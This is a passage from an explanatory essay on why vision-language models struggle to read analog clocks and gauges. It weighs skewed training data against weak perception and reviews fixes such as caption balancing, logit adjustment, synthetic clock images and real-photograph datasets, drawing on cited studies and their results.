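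Training on evenly spread readings can remove most of the default with a fairly small number of pictures. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the view, which Lin and colleagues take it to support, that the default came from skewed data. An answer of 10:10 almost never earned the 0.9 points, so this training would have discouraged it whether the model had picked it up from photographs, text about watches, or somewhere else. The team also didn't train a comparison copy on clocks set mostly to 10:10.

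A model can stop defaulting to 10:10 without learning to tell the time. Accuracy across all real instruments rose by only five points, and the largest gains were mainly on simple ones, such as single-needle dials and digital displays. The model may have replaced many of its 10:10 answers with other wrong times.

The fine-tuned copies are the clearest evidence against a simple version of the skew explanation. They learned from the same evenly distributed readings and improved a lot on artificial instruments, but they got worse on photographs of real ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the models learned details peculiar to the artificial pictures.

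Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-4o is consistent with this, since it also improved the model's reading of clocks from the same generator. The model's answers before fine-tuning were scattered, which suggests a missing skill more than a habit of answering 10:10. A shortage of training images showing other times could be one reason it lacked the skill.

### Unfamiliar dials and confused hands

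Fu and colleagues next tested GPT-4.1, which could already read their standard clocks. They drew two altered kinds of clock, one with a distorted dial, inspired by Salvador Dalí's melting watches, and one with thinner hands ending in arrowheads. They tested the model on clocks of each kind set to 150 random times, then fine-tuned it on 300 more pictures of each kind and tested it again.

| Kind of clock | Average error before fine-tuning | Average error after | Reduction |
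|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22% |

GPT-4.1's average error on random times was under four minutes, so it was not relying on 10:10. When the hands changed, the times were just as varied, but the average error rose to more than an hour. A surplus of 10:10 in the training data can't explain that increase. The increase suggests that the data covered a narrow range of clock styles, so the model learned to read clocks with ordinary hands but did not carry the skill over to others.

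Fu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the model mixing up the hands. Of the 144 thin-handed clocks whose errors they could classify, it mixed up the hands on 45, with an average error of 2 hours 48 minutes. On the other 99, it was off by about 15 minutes on average. Those 45 clocks accounted for about 84% of the total error. The model never mixed up the hands on the standard clocks. Fu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to rely on thickness to tell the hands apart, which works on most clocks but fails when both hands are thin.

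Fu and colleagues also checked whether thin hands are harder to see. They drew clocks with only an hour hand and asked the model which of the 60 marks it pointed to. The average error was 6.5 degrees with the normal hand and 8.1 degrees with the altered one, a small difference. But on complete clocks with altered hands, the model misjudged directions more than on standard clocks, even when it had identified the hands correctly. Fu and colleagues infer that trouble with one part of the task can make the model worse at the others. They give no human results for the altered clocks, so these may be somewhat harder for people too, though their claim that people could read them easily is plausible.

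Informal tests of two later models support the idea that telling the hands apart is a separate difficulty. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), an online essay, describes trials with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each model saw ten clocks with two long, thin hands five times each, and got 29 of 50 readings right. When the author coloured the hour hand red and the minute hand blue and told the models which was which, Sonnet got 43 right and Opus 38, and errors from swapping the hands almost disappeared.

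Many of the remaining errors came from converting the hand positions into a time. The models read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40, which is the mistake of taking the numeral nearest the hour hand. Adding the correct rule to the question fixed some of these clocks, but both models then read 1:15 as 12:15 in every trial. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% to 82%, while Opus's rose from 76% to 80%. Ten drawings are too few for precise rates, but these one-hour errors don't come from defaulting to 10:10 or failing to see the hands.

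Accounts differ on what the failure on unfamiliar styles means. Stanford HAI describes a later version of Fu's study in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clocks improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. It concludes that the difficulty lies less in the training data than in how models combine several visual clues. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The 5,000 clocks were all in familiar styles, so a model that needed more varied training data would have failed in the same way.

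Narrow training causes similar trouble in programs that have no language model to supply a likely answer. Lin and colleagues tested two older systems built to read gauges, after confirming that each worked on its own test pictures. On real dial meters from MeasureBench, one read 11.9% of the values correctly and the other 4.2%. They failed at different stages, including finding the gauge and tracing the pointer.

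### Gauges, rulers and plain pointers

Models aren't much better at reading instruments that photographers don't set to a favourite reading, though they should be if the surplus of 10:10 were the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on MeasureBench, read 30.2% of the real instruments correctly. It read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, but only 31.5% of dials, 21.9% of straight scales such as rulers, and 3.8% of instruments that combine several kinds of scale.

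Models usually recognise the instrument. Gemini named the right unit 96.2% of the time. In one example, three models correctly explained how to read an electricity meter with five small dials and then misread almost every pointer. When Lin and colleagues added detailed reading instructions, Gemini gained 1.6 points, GPT-5 gained 0.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained nothing. Letting the models reason at length before answering also made little difference. They conclude that the models can describe the procedure but can't locate pointers and marks precisely enough to use it.

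However, models also default to certain answers on gauges. The correct readings in MeasureBench are spread fairly smoothly, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers cluster at round numbers such as 10 and 20. Reinforcement learning reduced the clustering. Lin and colleagues attribute it to an expectation in the language model, and round numbers are common in text. A model that can't locate the needle precisely might also answer with the nearest printed number. Under either explanation, the bias toward round numbers doesn't come from how shops photograph gauges.

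*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* tested pointing on its own, without a clock or gauge. The models were shown a half-circle of letters from A to S, with a single line starting at its centre, and asked which letter the line pointed to. When the line reached the letters, Opus 4.7 was right in all 185 trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 94%. When it stopped three-quarters of the way there, their accuracy fell to 51% and 47%. When it stopped halfway, they scored 53% and 27%, and some of Opus's answers were at the opposite end of the half-circle. The models apparently had trouble extending a line across a gap.

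The hour hand may be harder for models to read than the minute hand because it usually stops well short of the numerals. That wouldn't fully explain their errors, though. The author expected lengthening both hands to fix the models' clock reading, but it didn't, because the hands became hard to tell apart.

In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the weakness inside the models. They generated images of clocks and gauges, varying the camera angle, lighting, reflections and blur without changing the reading. Accuracy fell sharply as the images moved away from a straight, well-lit view. Since the time stayed the same, a shortage of clocks showing that time can't explain the fall by itself, but a shortage of tilted clocks could, because sellers tend to photograph watches from the front. By Bayes' rule, a less clear view would also give any default reading more influence.

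Hu and colleagues then examined how the small model Qwen3-VL-4B represents these pictures as lists of numbers. Pictures showing the same reading should be close together, whatever the lighting. For 77% of the pictures, the closest match showed the same reading. But the groups overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. The researchers conclude that the model organises pictures more by appearance than by what the dial shows.

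That wording is a little strong, because the 77% means that much of the information is present. But the overlap would still make exact readings unreliable. Further training to group pictures of the same reading together raised the two figures to 90% and 0.34, so the weakness isn't a fixed limit of the model's design.

Faulty training data could itself cause weak perception. Captions rarely describe where a line points, so training puts little pressure on a model to record it accurately. The gauge results are evidence against a surplus of images showing one particular time as the main cause, but they don't rule out a shortage of exact descriptions of position and angle in the training data.

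### What could have raised the scores

The best score on ClockBench rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a single year. The web's surplus of clock images showing 10:10 can hardly have disappeared in that time, so developers have found ways around much of whatever harm it does. How they did so is unclear without access to their training data.

Some models may have been trained on clocks directly. Illingworth argues that the gap narrowed once clock reading became a benchmark, because a clock has a definite right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. Hu and colleagues note that the makers of the open model Molmo added a set of artificial clocks, PixMo-Clocks, to its training data. Güzelant and colleagues drew their training pictures from a public collection of a million artificial clocks. Fu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1 could read their standard dials because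 it had trained on extra clock pictures.

The uneven scores fit this account. In Stanford HAI's chart, GPT-5.2 High scored 15.0% and GPT-5.4 High scored 50.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 remained below 10%. If only one company had worked on clock reading, we would expect its models to improve sharply while an equally capable rival did not. But a better image encoder, or a tool for enlarging parts of a picture, could have the same effect.

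Models also seem to be improving at image tasks more broadly. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not. It still described their geometric reasoning as about as good as a young child's. Better general perception would raise clock scores even if the clock times in a model's training data stayed the same.

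Training a model on artificial clock images would not show which explanation is right, because it changes several things at once. A program that generates clocks with random times usually varies the dials and hands too, and it labels every image exactly. If the model then scored higher, the cause could be the even spread of times, the wider range of styles, or the exact labels.

Comparing two generations of one company's models gives a rough idea of how much defaulting to 10:10 matters. On MeasureBench's real clocks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 73% and the later Qwen3-VL-235B for 13%. Accuracy on all real dials rose from 12.2% to 23.5%. Clocks were only about a sixth of those dials, and the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much removing the default helps, but it suggests that most of the improvement still needed must come from other changes.

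To find out what changed in the strongest models, researchers would need each model's accuracy by time and clock style, and how often it still answers 10:10. The closest available evidence is indirect. Two of the automatic readers that Güzelant and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, accepted far fewer of the generated clocks when the requested times weren't quarter-hours, while the specialised clock reader accepted about the same share. If the specialised reader was right, these recent models read quarter-hours better than less familiar times. That could be a remaining effect of skewed data, or a hand pointing straight at the 3, 6, 9 or 12 could be easier to place to the minute than one pointing between two numerals.

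## What correcting the data achieves

Developers who want to counter a skew can discard some of the common pictures, adjust a model's scores to account for how common each answer was in training, or add pictures of whatever is scarce. Only adding pictures can show a model configurations that are missing from its data.

### Keeping fewer of the common pictures

OpenAI capped the number of pictures per search query when it built CLIP's training set, but published only a short description of its method. At Meta, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the procedure in *Demystifying CLIP Data* and called the result MetaCLIP. They began with 1.6 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl and a list of 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and the lexical database WordNet. They then counted how many captions contained each entry. 3.2% of the entries accounted for 94.5% of the matches, and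 114,000 entries matched nothing.

The program then decides at random which pairs to keep. An entry that occurs in $n$ captions selects each of its pairs with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{t}{n}\right), \qquad t = 20{,}000,$$

and a pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it. Suppose that "watch" occurs in two million captions and "steel" in four million. They select their pairs with probabilities of 1% and 0.5%, so a picture captioned "steel watch" has about a 1.5% chance of staying. If its caption also names a brand that occurs in only 5,000 captions, it is certain to stay.

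Capping reduced the pool to 400 million pairs. Xu and colleagues trained one small CLIP model on the capped set and another on the whole pool, for the same number of steps. The capped set gave better results on ImageNet (65.5% against 61.9%) and on average across 26 tests (58.2% against 56.6%), with a quarter of the data. But some subjects lost accuracy:

| Test | Whole pool | Capped set |
|---|---|---|
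| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Aircraft models | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| Pet breeds | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| Car models | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| Traffic signs | 41.4% | 35.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 58.2% | 41.5% |

The losses on digits may come from the cap itself, because "1", "2" and "3" are among the twenty most common entries and so lose nearly all their pairs. (Scores on that test also jump around between similar training sets.)

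With a larger pool, changing the cap mostly changed which subjects the models did better on. A cap of 20,000 gave a billion pairs and a cap of 170,000 gave 2.5 billion. Two mid-sized models trained on these sets averaged 63.2% and 63.5%. The lower cap gave better results on birds (77.5% to 71.4%), and the higher cap gave better results on cars (82.9% to 79.3%).

A single cap also works badly across languages, since even common words in a small language may never reach it. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each language its own cap, set so that entries below it account for about 6% of the matches in each language. In a small model trained on worldwide data, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%, but a model trained only on English reached 67.5%. This gap disappeared with a much larger model and 2.3 times as many training pairs, enough to keep the amount of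 English the same. That model scored 81.3%, against 80.4% for its English-only counterpart.

With the number of training pairs held constant, using worldwide data raised accuracy on a test of landmarks from 52.8% to 65.8% but left accuracy on the household photographs of Dollar Street unchanged at 37.2%.

### Choosing what to balance

MetaCLIP balances only the words in captions. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the method as an adjustment to the distribution of keywords. Like CLIP's cap, it therefore does not balance the times shown on the clocks. It could even raise the share of clocks showing 10:10, because shop photographs often have captions with rare brand and model names, which guarantee them a place in the dataset. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

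Several newer methods select pictures by their content instead of their captions. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) used an image encoder to match each picture with the nearest concepts on a list, then favoured pictures with rarer concepts. For *DINOv3* (2025), an image encoder trained without captions, Meta sorted public Instagram pictures into groups by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups. Meta's claim that the resulting 1.7 billion pictures guarantee balanced coverage of all the visual concepts on the web is too strong, because the groups can't be finer than the distinctions the encoder makes. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes one such group, whose common themes are beaches, sunsets and the sea. Groups that broad would put clocks showing 10:10 together with clocks showing 4:35.

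Builders of image generators also balance their training data by subject. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a system with more than 280,000 tags in a four-level hierarchy, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) sets a quota for each concept. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) combines the size of each of 10,000 categories with a score for how attractive its pictures are. Such a score could work against balance within a category if it favours polished product photographs, which are probably the source of the surplus of clocks showing 10:10.

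Developers can't balance every property at once, because the number of combinations grows too fast and many combinations have no pictures. Balancing one property can also disturb another. For example, removing pictures that show 10:10 removes mostly wristwatches, so evening out the times may leave too few watches in the set.

### Correcting the scores

*Logit adjustment* keeps every picture and changes the model's scores instead. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, proposed applying it either after training or as part of the loss. The method follows from Bayes' rule. For a picture $x$ and a time $y$ with training share $\pi_y$,

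$$\log P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y - \log P_{\text{train}}(x).$$

The last term is the same for every time, so it doesn't affect which time scores highest. A classifier's raw scores, called logits, match the left-hand side up to a constant. Subtracting $\log \pi_y$ from each score therefore leaves only $\log P(x \mid y)$, which measures how well the picture fits each time, regardless of how common that time is. Developers can also multiply the correction by a strength $\tau$, as *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) did for a dataset with 6,472 pictures of the most common snake and five of the rarest.

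Take the earlier example of 1,000 training clocks, with 970 at 10:10 and 10 at each of three other times. Suppose that a blurred picture fits 4:35 twenty times as well as it fits 10:10:

| Time | Training share | Model's probability | Log probability minus log share | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | 97% | 80.8% | −0.18 | 4.2% |
| 1:50 | 1% | 1.7% | 0.51 | 8.3% |
| 4:35 | 1% | 16.7% | 2.81 | 83.3% |
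| 8:20 | 1% | 0.8% | −0.18 | 4.2% |

Correcting the data changes the model's answer from 10:10 to 4:35. This helps on clocks with evenly spread times but hurts on further photographs like those in the training set.

If we remove the ten pictures of 4:35 from the training set, the share becomes zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula gives 4:35 an unlimited bonus. Using a tiny share instead of zero avoids the infinity, but the bonus is still the same for every picture, whichever time it shows, and the model has never learned what distinguishes a clock at 4:35. Even a handful of examples may be too few. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the method assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, which is unlikely when a rare class has only a few training pictures.

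Another difficulty with large vision-language models is that nobody knows how often each clock time appears in their training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes estimating the bias from the model's own average predictions instead. This method raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve classifiers that other researchers had already trained to handle rare classes. For clocks, the bias could be estimated by averaging a model's answers over evenly spread times. Correcting for it would remove a surplus of 10:10 answers, but it would not teach the model to locate the hands.

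Correcting too hard also has a price. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares logit adjustment with resampling, which shows rare classes to the model more often, on a set of small pictures in which the commonest class is 100 times as frequent as the rarest:

| Correction | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
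| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Using both corrects for the same imbalance twice. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination gained about 5 points on the rare classes but lost nearly 14 on the common ones.

### Drawing artificial clocks

Gaps in clock images are among the easiest to fill with generated pictures. In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) built a generator called SynClock that varies the time, face, numerals, marks and shape of the hands. They trained a specialised clock reader on its pictures and tested it on real clocks in COCO photographs, counting only clocks that a separate program had located correctly. An answer was right if it had the correct hour and was within a minute.

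| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain artificial clocks | 12.2% |
| With blur and colour changes | 16.3% |
| With pictures warped as if seen from different angles | 47.8% |
| With shadows and stray lines | 57.9% |
| With a network that straightens the dial first | 59.6% |
| With one round of real time-lapse video | 73.9% |
| With five rounds of video | 82.9% |

Every version included varied times, so varying the times achieved little on its own. Changing the viewpoint produced the largest gain of any single step.

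The video step needed no human labels. Yang and colleagues collected 3,443 time-lapse videos of clocks and had the model read every frame. Since time passes at a steady rate, the correct readings should lie on a straight line (with a jump each time the clock passes twelve). A program looked for the line that best fit the readings and kept a video if at least 70% of them were within three minutes of it. It then replaced the stray readings with the values on the line, and the model was trained on the corrected readings. As the model improved, it could label more videos, and by the fifth round 2,511 had passed.

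The finished system correctly read 77–80% of the clocks in three collections of real pictures, including those it had to locate itself. It still failed on clocks that run backwards, 24-hour clocks and unusual artistic designs. It also confused the hour and minute hands when they were similar in length, even when the hour hand's position between two numerals ruled out the swapped time.

There is indirect evidence that the artificial clocks in PixMo-Clocks helped Molmo in a similar way. The later Molmo2-8B read 20.1% of Hu and colleagues' artificial clocks exactly, compared with 6.3% for the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On gauges, Gemini did better, with 13.8% against Molmo2's 9.1%. If Molmo2 learned from the same kind of clock pictures, the skill carried over poorly to gauges, which also have pointers. This evidence is weak, though, because the two models differ in many other ways.

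### Seven thousand photographs against a hundred thousand drawings

In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether real photographs teach vision-language models more than artificial ones. Their dataset, TickTockVQA, has 12,483 pictures of clocks with hands. Some came from collections in which people had already labelled the objects, such as COCO and ImageNet. Others came from web collections whose captions the team searched for "clock" or "watch", and the rest were film frames. The team checked the pictures by eye, removed digital clocks and kept only some of those showing 10:10 and other over-represented times. At least two of the researchers read the time on each clock, and they settled disagreements together.

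The times are still unevenly distributed, with 1,759 clocks in the hour from 10:00 and 754 in the hour from 6:00, but every hour and every minute occurs. The team used 7,236 pictures for training and 5,247 from different collections for testing.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on either 100,000 pictures from a version of SynClock or 100,000 from CtrlClock, a set made by using an image generator to turn plain drawings into realistic scenes. They counted an answer as correct if the hour was right and the minutes were off by no more than two.

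| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| SynClock | 16.1% | 22.1% |
| CtrlClock | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| TickTockVQA photographs | 20.3% | 45.8% |
| Photographs, then training against swapped hands | 23.1% | 46.2% |

The photographs worked better in both models, and by a wide margin in Llama, despite their surplus of times around 10:10, which a generator can easily avoid. This suggests that variety in how clocks look matters more here than an even spread of times, which fits the results of Fu and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues on unfamiliar clocks and instruments.

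Some of the paper's other conclusions are less secure. Choi and colleagues suggest that CtrlClock did worse than SynClock because the image generator shifted the hands slightly, but CtrlClock did better for Llama. They also report that accuracy hardly improves beyond 100,000 SynClock pictures, but their figures for a million pictures are identical, on all four measures, to those given elsewhere for the standard SynClock run with swapped hands counted as correct. This looks like a copying error, so the paper doesn't establish that accuracy levels off.

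The reported accuracies for the specialised clock reader from 2021 also differ widely. Choi and colleagues give it 18.5% on their test set, whereas its makers reported 77–80% on pictures from the same three sources, under a stricter rule. The two teams cropped the pictures differently, which may explain the gap, but neither paper confirms this. If the original figures are right, a system trained on drawings and unlabelled video reads clocks far better than the best model in the new study. Real photographs would then be better training data for these particular vision-language models, but this would not show that training on artificial clocks has reached its limit.

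The training against swapped hands gives the model pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and makes it more likely to favor the right one. The wrong answer is the model's own misreading of the clock if it made one. Otherwise, it is the time you get by confusing the hour and minute hands, such as 12:15 for a clock at 3:00.

To measure the confusion, the team scored each model a second time, counting swapped readings as correct. The extra training reduced the difference between the two scores from 2.4 points to 2.0 for Qwen. For Llama, the reduction was too small to change the rounded figure of 2.3 points. Choi and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which overstates it. Exact swaps were a small part of the problem by then, making up about 4% of Llama's remaining errors.

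The best model still misread more than half of the clocks and was wrong by about an hour on average. It correctly read 62.7% of drawn or illustrated clocks, 50.6% of wall clocks and only 28.0% of wristwatches. It also did worse on dials without numerals (36.2%) than on those with Arabic ones (48.2%). Watches are small and reflective, and the dataset has fewer of them than wall clocks, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score on watches comes from having fewer examples and how much from harder pictures.

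### Keeping the reading constant while the picture changes

Hu and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-4B to group pictures of the same reading together, whatever the lighting or camera angle. They trained it in stages, starting with 400,000 sets of three artificial pictures. Two pictures in each set show the same reading under different conditions, and the third shows another reading. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance between the model's vectors for the first two, and $d_{\text{diff}}$ is the distance from the first to the third, training reduces

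$$\max(0,\; d_{\text{same}} - d_{\text{diff}} + m).$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the two readings are further apart. If the picture with the same reading is at a distance of 0.9, the picture with the other reading is at 0.5, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. The loss reaches zero once the picture with the other reading is further away than the picture with the same reading by at least the margin.

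Next, the model learned from 200,000 worked examples that go from the pointer's position to the reading. Finally, it practised on 1,273 real dials and received partial credit for close answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial clocks, clear view | 5.1% | 37.4% |
| Artificial clocks, changed angle and lighting | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Artificial gauges, clear view | 1.7% | 26.2% |
| Artificial gauges, changed angle and lighting | 1.0% | 18.4% |
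| Real dials in MeasureBench | 12.0% | 28.5% |
| Real digital displays in MeasureBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| Real straight scales in MeasureBench | 11.9% | 10.4% |

Every stage contributed. Without the first, for example, accuracy on the hardest clock pictures was 5.6% instead of 20.0%. The model's accuracy on clocks still falls by nearly half when the angle and lighting change, but its improvement on real dials is good evidence that it learned more than the look of the generator's pictures.

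### Does each correction fix only one gap?

Critics can object that this work fixes only the gaps researchers already know about. Someone notices that models can't read clocks, developers add clock images to the training data, and the score rises. This does nothing about the gaps nobody has noticed, and the higher score may even hide them.

The results above partly support this. Hu and colleagues' training improved the reading of dials but not of rulers or digital displays, although reading a ruler also means locating a mark on a scale. The 2021 clock reader was trained on an enormous variety of dials and still failed when one ran backwards. A reference drawing lets an image generator produce the particular clock drawn, but it doesn't make the next request any easier.

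Broad changes to the training data can improve abilities that nobody targeted. For example, Xu and colleagues' cap raised accuracy on birds, aircraft and pets. In MetaCLIP 2, adding non-English captions improved recognition of ImageNet's classes in English, if the model was large enough. Kempf and colleagues found that training on paintings and clip art helped CLIP recognise sketches.

The reply is persuasive for recognising objects, where the evidence covers many tests. It is much weaker for reading instruments, where training has mostly transferred only to closely similar instruments. Still, the objection is wrong if it implies that a trained model has only memorised more pictures. The 2021 reader could not have memorised the answers for thousands of real clocks it had never seen. It had learned a procedure that works over a limited range, and its practical value depends on how wide that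 range is.

Withholding some times from the training data could show whether a model has learned to measure the angles of clock hands or relies on similar examples. Higher scores on the usual tests can't show this. Researchers could train a model on every time except those between 4:00 and 4:59, then test it on the missing hour using familiar dials. The model should do almost as well on that hour as on other times if it has learned to measure angles, and much worse if it relies on similar examples. Leaving out scattered minutes would be a weaker test, because a model could guess 4:35 from training examples of 4:34 and 4:36.

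Web-trained models have already seen some clocks at every hour, so a test of what they can read without having seen it in training would have to use something new. An invented dial with ten hours would work if people could read it after the same short explanation. A second useful test would count how many examples a model needs to learn each new instrument. If the number falls as the model learns more instruments, it is building a general skill, but if every new dial takes another few thousand pictures, developers are only adding more cases. None of the clock studies described here withheld an hour or counted examples in this way.
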